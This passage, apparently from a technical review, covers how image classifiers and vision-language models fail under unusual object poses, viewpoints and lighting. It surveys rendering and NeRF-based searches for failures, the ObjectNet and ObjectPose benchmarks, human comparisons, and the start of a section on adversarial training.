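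The failures also carried over to other networks. Alcorn and colleagues collected poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, and found that AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. The AlexNet result is almost no evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses of the same objects wrong. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, is more informative. On 13 of the objects, it was right for 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently classified correctly, but for only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified.

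### Maps of a network's score

Random sampling measures how often a network fails but doesn't show where the failures occur. In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem mapped the probability that a network gives the correct label as a camera moves around an object. The horizontal axis is the camera's direction around the object, and the vertical axis is its angle above the horizon. They mapped four networks on 100 shapes from ten categories, with points 3 degrees apart, or about 4,000 pictures per object.

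Some of the maps contain areas called semantic traps, where the network fails even though it is right and very confident in the region around them. Inception-v3 had the clearest ones. A small change in camera angle reduced its confidence on one teapot from 100% to almost zero. Someone who tested only a few views on either side of such a trap would wrongly conclude that the network was reliable between them.

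Full maps are impractical for many parameters. Eight parameters with 180 values each would require 180^8, or about 10^18, pictures. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore also start from a single setting and grow a box around it for as long as the score inside stays high. They estimate that score from the box's corners, of which there are only 256 in eight dimensions. They then measure robustness by the average size of the boxes as a share of the whole space.

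| Network | Average robust share | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

Inception-v3 had the lowest error but the smallest robust share, which suggests that natural accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. ResNet-50's lead is less certain, because Hamdi and Ghanem kept only shapes that a ResNet recognised reasonably well on average across all the views, and this selection may have favoured it. The corner method could also miss a trap in the middle of a box.

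When the researchers averaged the maps of different networks, some of the holes remained. For example, the networks tended to fail on cups seen from the same angles. The researchers take this as a sign that ImageNet contains few photographs from those angles. That explanation only partly fits the YOLOv3 result, because that detector was trained on other photographs.

### Lighting as a sum of smooth patterns

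A search over lighting needs a short list of numbers that can describe almost any light. Liu, Tao and colleagues use spherical harmonics, which do for light what pure tones do for sound. Any sound is a sum of tones of different frequencies, and any pattern of light arriving from all around an object is, in the same way, a sum of fixed patterns Y_lm on a sphere:

u(ω) ≈ Σ U_lm Y_lm(ω)

The pattern with l = 0 is uniform light from all directions. The three patterns with l = 1 each brighten one side and darken the opposite one, and higher values of l add finer patches. There are 2l + 1 patterns for each l, so going up to l = 6 gives 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 13 = 49 patterns. Each pattern has one coefficient U_lm for each of red, green and blue. A few of the coarsest patterns are enough to reproduce how a matt object looks to within about 1%, because matt surfaces blur the light that falls on them.

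Putting this sum into the earlier formula removes the integral:

brightness = ρ Σ k_l U_lm Y_lm(n)

The k_l are known constants. Brightness is a weighted sum of the lighting coefficients, so its derivative with respect to U_lm is ρ k_l Y_lm(n). Outlines cause no difficulty here because changing the light does not move the objects. In a renderer with shadows, they would cause the same difficulty as before, because the edge of a shadow moves with the lamp.

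With these derivatives, Liu, Tao and colleagues needed only a few seconds to find lighting that caused a misclassification. Under one such light, ResNet-101 labelled a T-shirt as a miniskirt, though it had previously recognised the shirt with 86% confidence. They also caused a banana to be misclassified as a slug by slightly moving the vertices of the mesh, which changes the direction each triangle faces and so its shading. Failures were harder to find when they restricted the search to natural skylight, described by two angles for the sun and one number for haze, but they still found some.

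Lighting that caused errors in the original views was much more likely than a change of shape to cause them from new camera positions. A light optimised for one view made the network misclassify 29.4% of 500 views that it had originally classified correctly, and a light optimised for five views made it misclassify 64.2%. For changes of shape, the figures were 0.6% and 3.6%. In practice, a camera moving past a badly lit sign would get little help from the change of angle.

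The lights that Liu, Tao and colleagues optimised against a ResNet also fooled AlexNet 81.2% of the time and the more modern DenseNet 43.5% of the time.

### Searching an object rebuilt from photographs

All these searches need a 3D model, and most real objects don't have one. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, build one from photographs with a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour c and a density τ, which is high inside solid matter and zero in empty air. To find the colour of a pixel, the program follows the line of sight, samples points along it and adds up their colours:

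colour = Σ T_i α_i c_i

α_i = 1 − exp(−τ_i δ_i)

T_i = (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2) … (1 − α_(i−1))

Here δ_i is the distance to the next point, α_i is the share of light that point i blocks, and T_i is the share that gets past the points in front of it. If three points in a row each block half the light, they contribute 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the pixel's colour. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match the photographs, and the network can then produce views that nobody photographed.

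ViewFool searches over six camera parameters, v. Instead of the single worst viewpoint, it looks for a probability distribution p(v) over harmful viewpoints:

max over p of E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ H(p)

H is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the distribution spreads out, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0, the best distribution would shrink to a single viewpoint. That would be of little use in the real world, since nobody can hold a camera at that exact spot. It might also fool the classifier only because of a flaw in the NeRF that the real object lacks. Such a flaw is unlikely to fool the classifier across a range of viewpoints, so a spread-out distribution is more likely to reflect a real weakness.

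Density in a NeRF can fade gradually, so there are no sudden outlines and the pictures are differentiable in principle. In practice, computing the gradient for one picture of 400 × 400 pixels took more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory, so Dong and colleagues estimate its direction by sampling. At each step, they draw 50 viewpoints from the current distribution, render and classify the view from each, and move the distribution towards the viewpoints with a high loss. They take 100 steps, which requires 5,000 pictures per object.

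They tested the method on 100 synthetic objects so they could compare the NeRF's picture with one of the original 3D model from the same viewpoint. Error rates on ordinary views were about 19% for ResNet-50 and 21% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, when both the position and the angle of the camera could change.

| Picture | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
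| NeRF, random viewpoints | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| NeRF, viewpoint found with λ = 0 | 96 | 91 |
| NeRF, viewpoint found with λ = 0.01 | 98 | 92 |
| Original model, viewpoint found with λ = 0 | 87 | 77 |
| Original model, viewpoint found with λ = 0.01 | 91 | 88 |

Some of the failures came from the NeRF. When the original 3D model replaced the reconstruction, the transformer's error fell by 14 percentage points without the entropy term and by only 4 points with it. The term had a smaller effect for ResNet-50, reducing the drop from 9 points to 7, a difference of two objects out of 100.

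The entropy term widened the distribution, raising the standard deviation of the yaw angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees for ResNet-50. But the distribution still has a single centre, so it covers one region of harmful views and can miss another on the far side of the object. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), which trains networks on harmful views, criticises ViewFool for failing to find diverse ones. Dong and colleagues had suggested running the search several times from different starting points, which would help but would multiply an already large amount of computation.

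To test this on real objects, the researchers took 100 phone photographs of each of eight objects, including a pineapple, a shoe and a keyboard, built a NeRF of each and searched it for viewpoints that cause misclassification. They then filmed each real object from around the viewpoint found and ran ResNet-50 on 100 frames. It misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven objects and none for the eighth, an orange. An orange looks much the same from every angle, which would explain the exception. Alcorn and colleagues had likewise found that Inception-v3 was far more accurate on ball-like objects.

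### Relighting a photograph with a learned model

A learned model can also replace the renderer. In an early attack of this kind, Zeng and colleagues searched using a network trained to imitate a renderer. Liu, Tao and colleagues criticise this attack because the network was biased towards the style of its training pictures and the attack took 12 minutes on average to find a failure.

Relighting models have since become good enough to apply to ordinary photographs. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, use one called IC-Light for their Illumination Transformation Attack on VLMs. They describe the lighting as a set of N point lights, each with a position (x, y), an intensity I and a radius r. The light that reaches a point z is

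F(z) = Σ I_i exp( −‖z − (x_i, y_i)‖² / 2r_i² )

Each light is a soft round glow that fades with distance from its centre. IC-Light, a diffusion model (an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step), produces the relit picture from the photograph and this pattern. Since the attack can't get gradients through that process, it uses an evolutionary search, which draws a batch of lighting set-ups, keeps the more harmful ones and draws the next batch near them. One penalty discourages pictures that look too different from the original, and another keeps the lights from merging into one.

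Liu, Ruan and colleagues optimised the lights against versions of CLIP and report that the resulting pictures also significantly reduced the performance of LLaVA-1.6, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which answer questions about images. These are all older models, and newer ones may be more robust. The result still adds to Saxena and colleagues' finding that darkening whole pictures caused small losses, because several separate lights change the pattern of light and shade, which uniform darkening preserves.

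The attack is less physically realistic than its formula suggests. The lights have a position in the picture but no depth, so IC-Light has to estimate how they would illuminate objects without information about their 3D shape. It may produce shading that no real lamp could, or alter the object itself. The penalty on visible differences limits these errors but doesn't guarantee that the picture is physically possible.

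### Do rendered failures carry over to photographs?

A classifier might fail on a rendered picture because the pose is unusual or because the picture looks artificial. Alcorn and colleagues measured 83.23% accuracy on renderings of the same 3D models in ordinary poses, which is evidence against the second explanation. They also matched 56 photographs with renderings of the same object in the same pose and on the same background. Inception-v3 gave both pictures the same label in 40 of the pairs (71.43%). A single failure on a rendering is therefore uncertain evidence that the pose caused it, even if the overall pattern is sound.

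Alcorn and colleagues also ran a check in the opposite direction, rebuilding in the renderer 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the network misclassified the rendering 98.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the roughly 97% for random poses. When the photograph looked ordinary, the network classified about 45% of the renderings correctly, so the renderings were, if anything, easier than the photographs. They also filmed four real objects from strange angles and found frames that the network misclassified, which shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

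The test in *ViewFool* is more direct because it uses a camera to check for failures predicted from the reconstruction. Seven successes out of eight is a good record, but the sample is small. The 100 frames of each film show nearly the same view, so they count for little more than one observation per object. Liu, Tao and colleagues photographed real oranges under projected patterns of light, but they used the pictures to test a training method, not to check whether the harmful lighting they had computed would also cause errors in a real room.

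Missing backgrounds are a separate concern, since classifiers often use the surroundings as a clue. Alcorn and colleagues rendered their objects against a plain colour so that the network had to recognise the object itself. The ordinary views also lacked a real background, so this alone can't explain the fall from 83% to 3%. A missing background could still matter more for odd poses, where a road under an overturned bus might have been the best remaining clue. Alcorn and colleagues say that harmful poses are easy to find on real backgrounds too. Dong and colleagues put white paper under their eight objects, but they also found harmful views of a chair, a keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light in their normal surroundings.

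People might not be able to name the object either, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Hamdi and Ghanem note that researchers in their laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle, but that is only one object. Dong and colleagues limited the camera's range to keep the objects recognisable. Alcorn and colleagues set no such limit, and their random poses include buses seen from below and distant objects that fill only a small part of the frame. They say that people can recognise many of the misclassified pictures, but they also call naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. Their 3.09% figure therefore reflects both failures of the network and pictures that may have no clear answer. Separating the two requires measuring human accuracy on the same views.

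ImageNet's label list adds a smaller error of the same kind, because it has separate categories for a computer keyboard and a space bar. ResNet-50 classified one frame of the real keyboard in *ViewFool* as "space bar", which counts as a failure even though a space bar was presumably in the picture.

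## Benchmarks of pose, viewpoint and lighting, and comparisons with people

A search for failures produces a different set of hard pictures for each network, which makes networks difficult to compare. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled pictures that researchers can show to any network. They can also show the pictures to people, whose scores help separate a network's failures from views in which nobody could recognise the object.

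### Staged, rendered and generated pictures

The most realistic way to build a benchmark of pose and viewpoint is to photograph real objects in prescribed positions. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid workers to do this in their own homes. A phone app showed the name of an object, such as a chair, and a box turning into the required position. Labels on the box marked the sides that stood for the chair's front and top. The worker took the chair to a given room, lined it up with the box and photographed it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. The app chose at random among four kinds of room, three viewpoints and 50 rotations.

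ImageNet mostly shows chairs upright and in the places where chairs normally stand, so a network can use pose and location as clues. Choosing both at random removes many of these clues. Barbu and colleagues also gave workers no example pictures, so that the workers wouldn't all pick the same kind of chair. The researchers checked all 95,824 submitted pictures by hand and kept 50,000, in 313 classes. In 23% of the submissions, the worker had photographed a screen instead of an object.

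The workers who photographed objects for ObjectNet matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and nobody controlled the lighting or the clutter in the room, so ObjectNet pictures differ from ImageNet pictures in several ways at once. The classes include only objects that a person can safely pick up and turn, which excludes beds and cars.

ImageNet-ES consists of photographs of ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen, taken with a real camera under varied room light and camera settings such as shutter speed. This setup allows close control over exposure and captures real sensor noise. But the room light falls on the screen, not on the pictured objects, so changing it can't move the shadows in the scene.

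Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, built a dataset called ObjectPose from 17 detailed 3D models, including an airliner, a park bench and a shopping cart. They rendered 27,540 pictures by turning each object through a full circle about its yaw, pitch and roll axes, one axis at a time, in front of three backgrounds. Only the angle changes within each series, so any change in a classifier's predicted label must come from the angle.

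PUG, a set rendered with the video-game engine Unreal, has many more objects and also varies their size and texture, the camera and the light. ImageNet-V measures how well a network classifies rendered views that ViewFool found would fool other networks. 3D Common Corruptions starts from photographs. A program estimates how far away each part of the scene is, then adds effects that depend on distance, such as fog or a change of focus. These sets lose realism, and often variety, since good 3D models are scarce.

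Image generators can easily produce varied pictures. ImageNet-D used a diffusion model to generate objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, and kept pictures that several existing networks misclassified. This method gave no exact control over angles or lighting, so the set is of little use for measuring robustness to pose. The generator may also draw the requested object badly, so people have to check the labels.

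### Five scores

Let N be a network's natural accuracy and S its accuracy on the altered pictures. For object i seen from view v, let a_i(v) be 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Five scores are common:

- Accuracy drop is N − S, in percentage points.
- Relative drop is (N − S) / N, the share of the natural accuracy that disappears.
- Accuracy by angle is the average of a_i(v) over all objects, computed separately for each angle.
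- Worst-view accuracy is worst-case accuracy over the tested views, which is the average over objects of the minimum of a_i(v).
- Effective robustness is S − β(N), where β is a curve fitted to many other networks. It gives the altered accuracy that is typical for a network with natural accuracy N.

Worst-view accuracy can be far below the lowest accuracy at any single angle. If a test has ten objects and ten angles, and the network misses each object at exactly one angle, different for each object, then accuracy is 90% at every angle but worst-view accuracy is zero.

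The scores can also rank two networks differently. The table describes two hypothetical networks, A and B, using an assumed fitted curve of β(N) = 1.2N − 38, in per cent.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on turned objects | 72% | 45% |
| Accuracy drop | 18 points | 15 points |
| Relative drop | 20% | 25% |
| Effective robustness | +2 points | +11 points |

B has the smaller accuracy drop and the higher effective robustness, while A has the smaller relative drop. A is the better choice for sorting parcels because it correctly classifies far more of the turned objects. B is more interesting to researchers who study training methods because its accuracy on turned objects is much higher than its modest natural accuracy would predict.

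Further training can raise a model's accuracy on ImageNet while lowering it on ObjectNet. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) describes how a small CLIP model was trained further on captioned web pictures with three different losses. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 64.4% to between 65.3% and 66.6%, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 54.7% to between 51.0% and 51.6%. The loss that did best on ImageNet did worst on ObjectNet, although the three ObjectNet results were within 0.6 percentage points of each other.

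Errors in ImageNet's labels also affect every score that uses N. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the pictures deserved more than one label. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for networks trained on ImageNet-style labels and by 5% to 6% for large multimodal models. A drop measured from the old labels is therefore probably too small, and more so for the multimodal models.

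### ObjectNet's large drop

ObjectNet shares 113 of its classes with ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on those classes. All six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures than on ImageNet's. The later networks did better on both datasets, but the gap hardly changed. In a preliminary test, seven people identified the objects in each scene correctly about 95% of the time.

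To find out what caused the drop, Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy at the best and worst settings of each control. They report a gap of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But they sorted the settings from best to worst within each class before averaging across classes. This produces a gap even when the setting makes no difference, because some setting in each class will score highest by chance.

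Each class has about 164 pictures, or about 55 per viewpoint, and ResNet-152's accuracy was 29%. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of roughly 10 points between the best and worst of three viewpoints, and roughly 13 between the best and worst of four backgrounds. This makes the 15-point gaps weak evidence that background or viewpoint matters much. The same objection applies to the claim that choosing only the better settings mostly restores performance to ImageNet levels, but not to the overall drop in accuracy.

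Barbu and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet pictures. A few examples should have fixed most of the problem if the network had merely been unfamiliar with the style of the photographs. Eight pictures per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class to only 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. The licence otherwise forbids training on ObjectNet, and a thin red border around every picture makes copies easier to find in training collections.

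### The dispute over cropping and labels

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that ObjectNet mixes two tasks. ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show a room with several objects in it. A network may therefore correctly name a table in the picture but be marked wrong because the label is "banana". Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures in the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

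Across all classes, cropping added 20 to 30 points. The gain over the published ObjectNet scores was only 10 to 15 points, because Borji didn't have the original code and his own gave lower scores on the uncropped pictures. The true benefit of cropping is therefore uncertain. Even if it added 30 points to the published scores, a gap of at least 15 points would remain, and Borji agrees that networks do badly on the dataset. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), a later version of the analysis, reaches the same conclusion.

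Besides separating the two tasks, cropping enlarges the object and removes most of the background, which is one of the things ObjectNet was designed to vary. The cropped score better shows whether an odd pose prevents recognition, while the score on the whole picture is closer to what a phone app user would experience in a cluttered kitchen.

Borji also found pictures with wrong labels, including one labelled as a pillow and one labelled as a skirt, and others that he thought people would find extremely hard, such as a tennis racket and a shovel. Some classes are easily confused, such as bath towels and bed sheets. He doesn't count these cases, so how much they contribute to the drop is unknown. Barbu and colleagues deliberately kept some difficult pictures by telling their checkers to reject only clear violations, so that the dataset wouldn't contain only pictures that are easy for people.

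### ObjectNet scores in 2025

Scores have risen a great deal since then. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that Meta's model of the same name scores 88.2% on the shared classes. Like CLIP, the model classifies pictures without training on ImageNet's labels (zero-shot classification). *DINOv3* (2025) instead compares several models using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on each unchanged model's embeddings of ImageNet pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

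| Model and method | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, zero-shot | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Perception Encoder, linear probe | 89.3 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3, linear probe | 88.4 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2, linear probe | 89.1 | 78.6 |
| DINOv2, linear probe | 87.3 | 66.4 |

ObjectNet now looks easier than ImageNet in the zero-shot rows, at least partly because its score covers only 113 classes, while the ImageNet score covers a thousand. Wrong labels also lower the ImageNet score. The drop in these rows is therefore not comparable with the original drop of 40 to 45 points, which Barbu and colleagues measured using the same classes for both datasets.

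With a linear probe, Perception Encoder scores 3.9 points higher on ImageNet than zero-shot, but 8 points lower on ObjectNet. One likely reason is that a classifier trained on ImageNet learns regularities in its images, such as the usual poses and surroundings of each object. The two papers may also have given the models different numbers of labels to choose from, which alone would change the scores. Either way, two ObjectNet scores are comparable only if they were measured with the same method.

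Accuracy on a standard test set such as ImageNet is a poor substitute for testing with varied poses. DINOv3 scores only 1.1 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet but 12.6 points higher on ObjectNet. ObjectNet varies the room and the particular object as well as the pose, so we can't tell from its scores how much of that gain comes from coping with unusual views.

### Turned objects and very large training collections

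ObjectPose isolates the effect of an object's angle because Abbas and Deny included only objects that an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90% of the time when shown within 10 degrees of upright. They tested 38 networks (37 by a later count) on the remaining angles. Accuracy fell by 29.5 percentage points on average, and the drop for individual networks ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

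Accuracy was lowest at about 90 degrees from upright and recovered somewhat towards 180. Turning the object within the plane of the picture reduced most networks' accuracy nearly as much as turning it in depth. This is surprising, since an in-plane turn hides no part of the object. The networks with the best scores were an exception and handled in-plane turns much better. Some of them had been trained on rotated pictures, but this didn't make them fully robust to turns in depth.

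The size of the training set made the clearest difference. Networks trained only on ImageNet's standard set of about a million pictures did worst, and those trained on a larger version with 14 million did better. Networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures did best. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points.

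Size alone doesn't explain this result:

- SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did no better than EfficientNet-L2. Its training included only cropping and flipping, while EfficientNet-L2's also included rotations and shears.
- A smaller network, EfficientNet-B7, trained by the same method on the same 300 million pictures, did about as well as many networks trained on far fewer. It had 66 million weights, compared with 480 million for EfficientNet-L2.
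- CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, did worse than its collection would suggest. Unlike the others, it had no final training on ImageNet's labels.

A large training set probably helps because it contains more unusual views. A network may also learn from seeing many turned chairs to recognize turned benches, but ObjectPose can't separate the two explanations. Training on video may help too. When Meta's researchers continued training an early version of Perception Encoder on 17 million captioned videos, its ObjectNet score rose from 85.8% to 87.5%, while its ImageNet score rose only from 83.3% to 83.7%. The larger gain on ObjectNet might be because videos often show an object from changing angles, but the researchers didn't test this.

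Abbas and Deny also combined changes. Turning the objects about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points. When they varied the size of the object too, the total drop was between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, they could predict the result by multiplying two accuracies:

P(correct when turned and resized) ≈ P(correct when turned) × P(correct when resized)

For example, a network that correctly classifies 80% of turned objects and 75% of resized ones should correctly classify 60% of objects that are both turned and resized. If accuracies also multiply in this way for other changes, a network that tolerates each change fairly well can still fail often when a scene combines several.

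Accuracy fell less on photographs. Abbas and Deny selected about 10,000 pictures in ten classes from CO3D, a dataset that people made by walking around everyday objects with a camera. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of mostly ordinary views, and four of the networks with very large training collections lost almost nothing. But filming this way doesn't produce upside-down views, so CO3D is closer to normal phone footage than to the unusual poses of an accident scene, which ObjectPose resembles more.

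### People and networks on the same pictures

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and networks the same test. They rotated 3D models of 51 kinds of object, such as a violin and a fire engine, into 180 random poses each. EfficientNet-L2, the best network in the ObjectPose test, then labelled all the poses. For each object, the researchers kept one upright picture, one rotated picture that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one that it mislabelled. EfficientNet made no errors on six objects, so the final set had 51 + 51 + 45 = 147 pictures.

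Each question offered two labels, the correct one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated highly. The 24 observers saw each object in only one pose. Half of them saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured noise then followed to interrupt further processing. The observers later repeated the test with no time limit and took 2 seconds per picture on average. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50.

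| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
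| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With enough time, people recognised turned objects as well as upright ones. This partly answers the worry that the strange poses in such tests have no clear label. The worry still applies to the 3% accuracy that Alcorn and colleagues measured for Inception-v3, because their views were more extreme and the network had to choose among a thousand labels.

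Accuracy on a two-way choice overstates how many pictures the networks recognised, because some guesses are correct. If a person or network recognises a share k of the pictures and guesses the rest, the expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. By this formula, SWAG recognised about 40% of the turned objects, and people without a time limit about 98%. The correction is rough, because the wrong label was one that another network had rated as plausible, so more than half of the guesses may have been wrong.

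The selection of pictures favours people over networks, because nearly half of the turned pictures were chosen because they had fooled EfficientNet, and networks tend to share weaknesses. Ollikka and colleagues therefore looked separately at the turned pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. The five vision-only networks averaged 80.0% on these and 54.2% on the others. SWAG scored 82% on the correctly labelled pictures, and people scored nearly 100%.

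This check is convincing because its bias favours the networks. Pictures that one network labelled correctly should be easier than average for other networks, yet people still did much better on them. A fair sample of random poses would fall between the two halves in difficulty. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses, and weighting the halves accordingly gives the five networks an average accuracy of about 76%.

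The artificial look of the pictures can't explain much of the gap either, because all five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% on renderings of the same objects turned by no more than 10 degrees.

### What the extra time does

With a limit of 40 milliseconds, people's accuracy on turned objects fell to the networks' level (69.8%, almost the same as SWAG), but they still scored 90.2% on upright ones. A vision-only network of this kind does the same amount of computation for every picture, while a person can look longer at a difficult one.

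Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the extra time to collect more evidence from a noisy signal, or to pass information back and forth between its visual areas. They also suggest that eye movements might help, but these start too late to explain the rise from 69.8% to 88.4% between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The experiment can't distinguish between the first two explanations.

Similar scores don't mean similar mistakes. To compare the mistakes, Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

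κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, and c_exp is the agreement that chance would produce. If two viewers are each right 70% of the time, c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If they agree on 79% of the pictures, κ is 0.21/0.42 = 0.5.

The networks were significantly more consistent with each other than with people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. For example, the networks classified a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. People, but not the networks, mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that networks rely more on details, and people with little viewing time more on structure. This is plausible, but they base it on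 their interpretation of a few examples, and they say a proper test would have to vary texture and shape separately.

### Gemini and later models

Gemini 1.5 Flash's error rate on pictures of turned objects was about one percentage point higher than people's. It scored 4.7 points lower on the pictures that EfficientNet had mislabelled than on those it had labelled correctly, compared with 26 points lower for the vision-only networks. Google has published little about how it trained the model, so the reason is unclear. The training data may have included many turned objects, or these same 3D models, which were available online. It may also have helped that Gemini, like people, could compare the picture with both labels before answering, but Claude 3 Opus could do this too and scored below chance.

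Rewording the question lowered Gemini's score on the harder half of the turned pictures from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. Differences of a few points between the VLMs therefore mean little, but the gap between Gemini and Claude is far too large to be explained by the wording.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with later ones, though newer models have been tested on related abilities. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) asked VLMs whether an object had turned between two pictures and by how much. Nine open models detected a turn 84.2% of the time on average, but they scored 37.1% and 39.2% on two tasks that required judging its size. Guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 93.3% and 88.9%. Proprietary models did better, but they were also worse at judging the size of a turn than at detecting one. As with *RotBench*,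 a model could fail this test and still name every turned object correctly.

*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether VLMs could recognise a shape when it appeared in a different setting. The models scored far below people, but no worse in 3D scenes than in flat pictures. They recognised the shapes of familiar kinds of object much better than abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both. This fits the idea that models cope with unusual views mainly for objects that were common in their training data. If so, good scores on common objects would be a poor guide to performance on rare ones.

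### Matching parts across views

In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven image models on photographs of 15 kinds of object, such as sofas and toy dragons, taken every 15 degrees over a quarter turn. The models had to segment the photographs, marking the pixels that belong to each object, rather than classify whole pictures.

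The method needs no training. It cuts reference photographs into patches and stores the model's embedding of each patch with its correct label, such as "sofa" or "background". For each patch of a new view, it finds the 30 most similar stored patches and combines their labels. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together. For example, if two 100-pixel regions share 80 pixels, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

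In the easiest setting, the stored photographs came from four angles (0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees). In the hardest, they all came from 0 degrees, and the new views were up to 90 degrees away.

| Model | Four stored angles | One stored angle | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
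| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

DINOv3 had the highest score in both settings and the smallest relative drop. Lilova and colleagues think its training may be responsible, because DINO models learn to give similar embeddings to different altered versions of the same picture. The scores varied a lot between kinds of object, with standard deviations of about 0.15, so the smaller differences between models are uncertain.

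With a linear probe, SigLIP 2 scores almost the same as DINOv3 on ObjectNet (78.6% and 79.0%), but it scores far lower in Lilova and colleagues' test. The comparison isn't exact, because Lilova and colleagues used much smaller versions of both models. Still, a model can name an object from an unusual angle without matching its parts from one view to the next, so neither model's score in their test is evidence of how well it classifies turned objects.

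## Training on randomly and adversarially transformed images

The simplest way to reduce errors on rotated images is to train on rotated images. The same approach works for any semantic perturbation that a program can apply to a training image, and it doesn't require changing the network's design. The main choices are which altered copies to train on and how to handle them in the loss.

### Three kinds of training step

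A network trains in many small steps, each on a batch of images. The forward pass computes the network's outputs and the loss. The backward pass computes how each weight affects the loss, and each weight then changes slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A step of random augmentation, the plainest form of data augmentation, goes as follows:

1. For each image x, draw one setting φ at random from the allowed set Φ.
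2. Run the network on the altered copy t(x; φ) and compute the loss.
3. Run the backward pass and adjust the weights.

Worst-of-k training adds a small search:

1. For each image, draw k settings at random.
2. Run the network on all k altered copies.
3. Keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the rest.
4. Run the backward pass for that copy alone and adjust the weights.

A consistency penalty compares the network's outputs on two versions of an image. Let q(x) be the list of probabilities the network assigns to the labels for an image x.

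1. Run the network on the original image x.
2. Choose an altered copy x′, either at random or by searching for a harmful one, and run the network on it.
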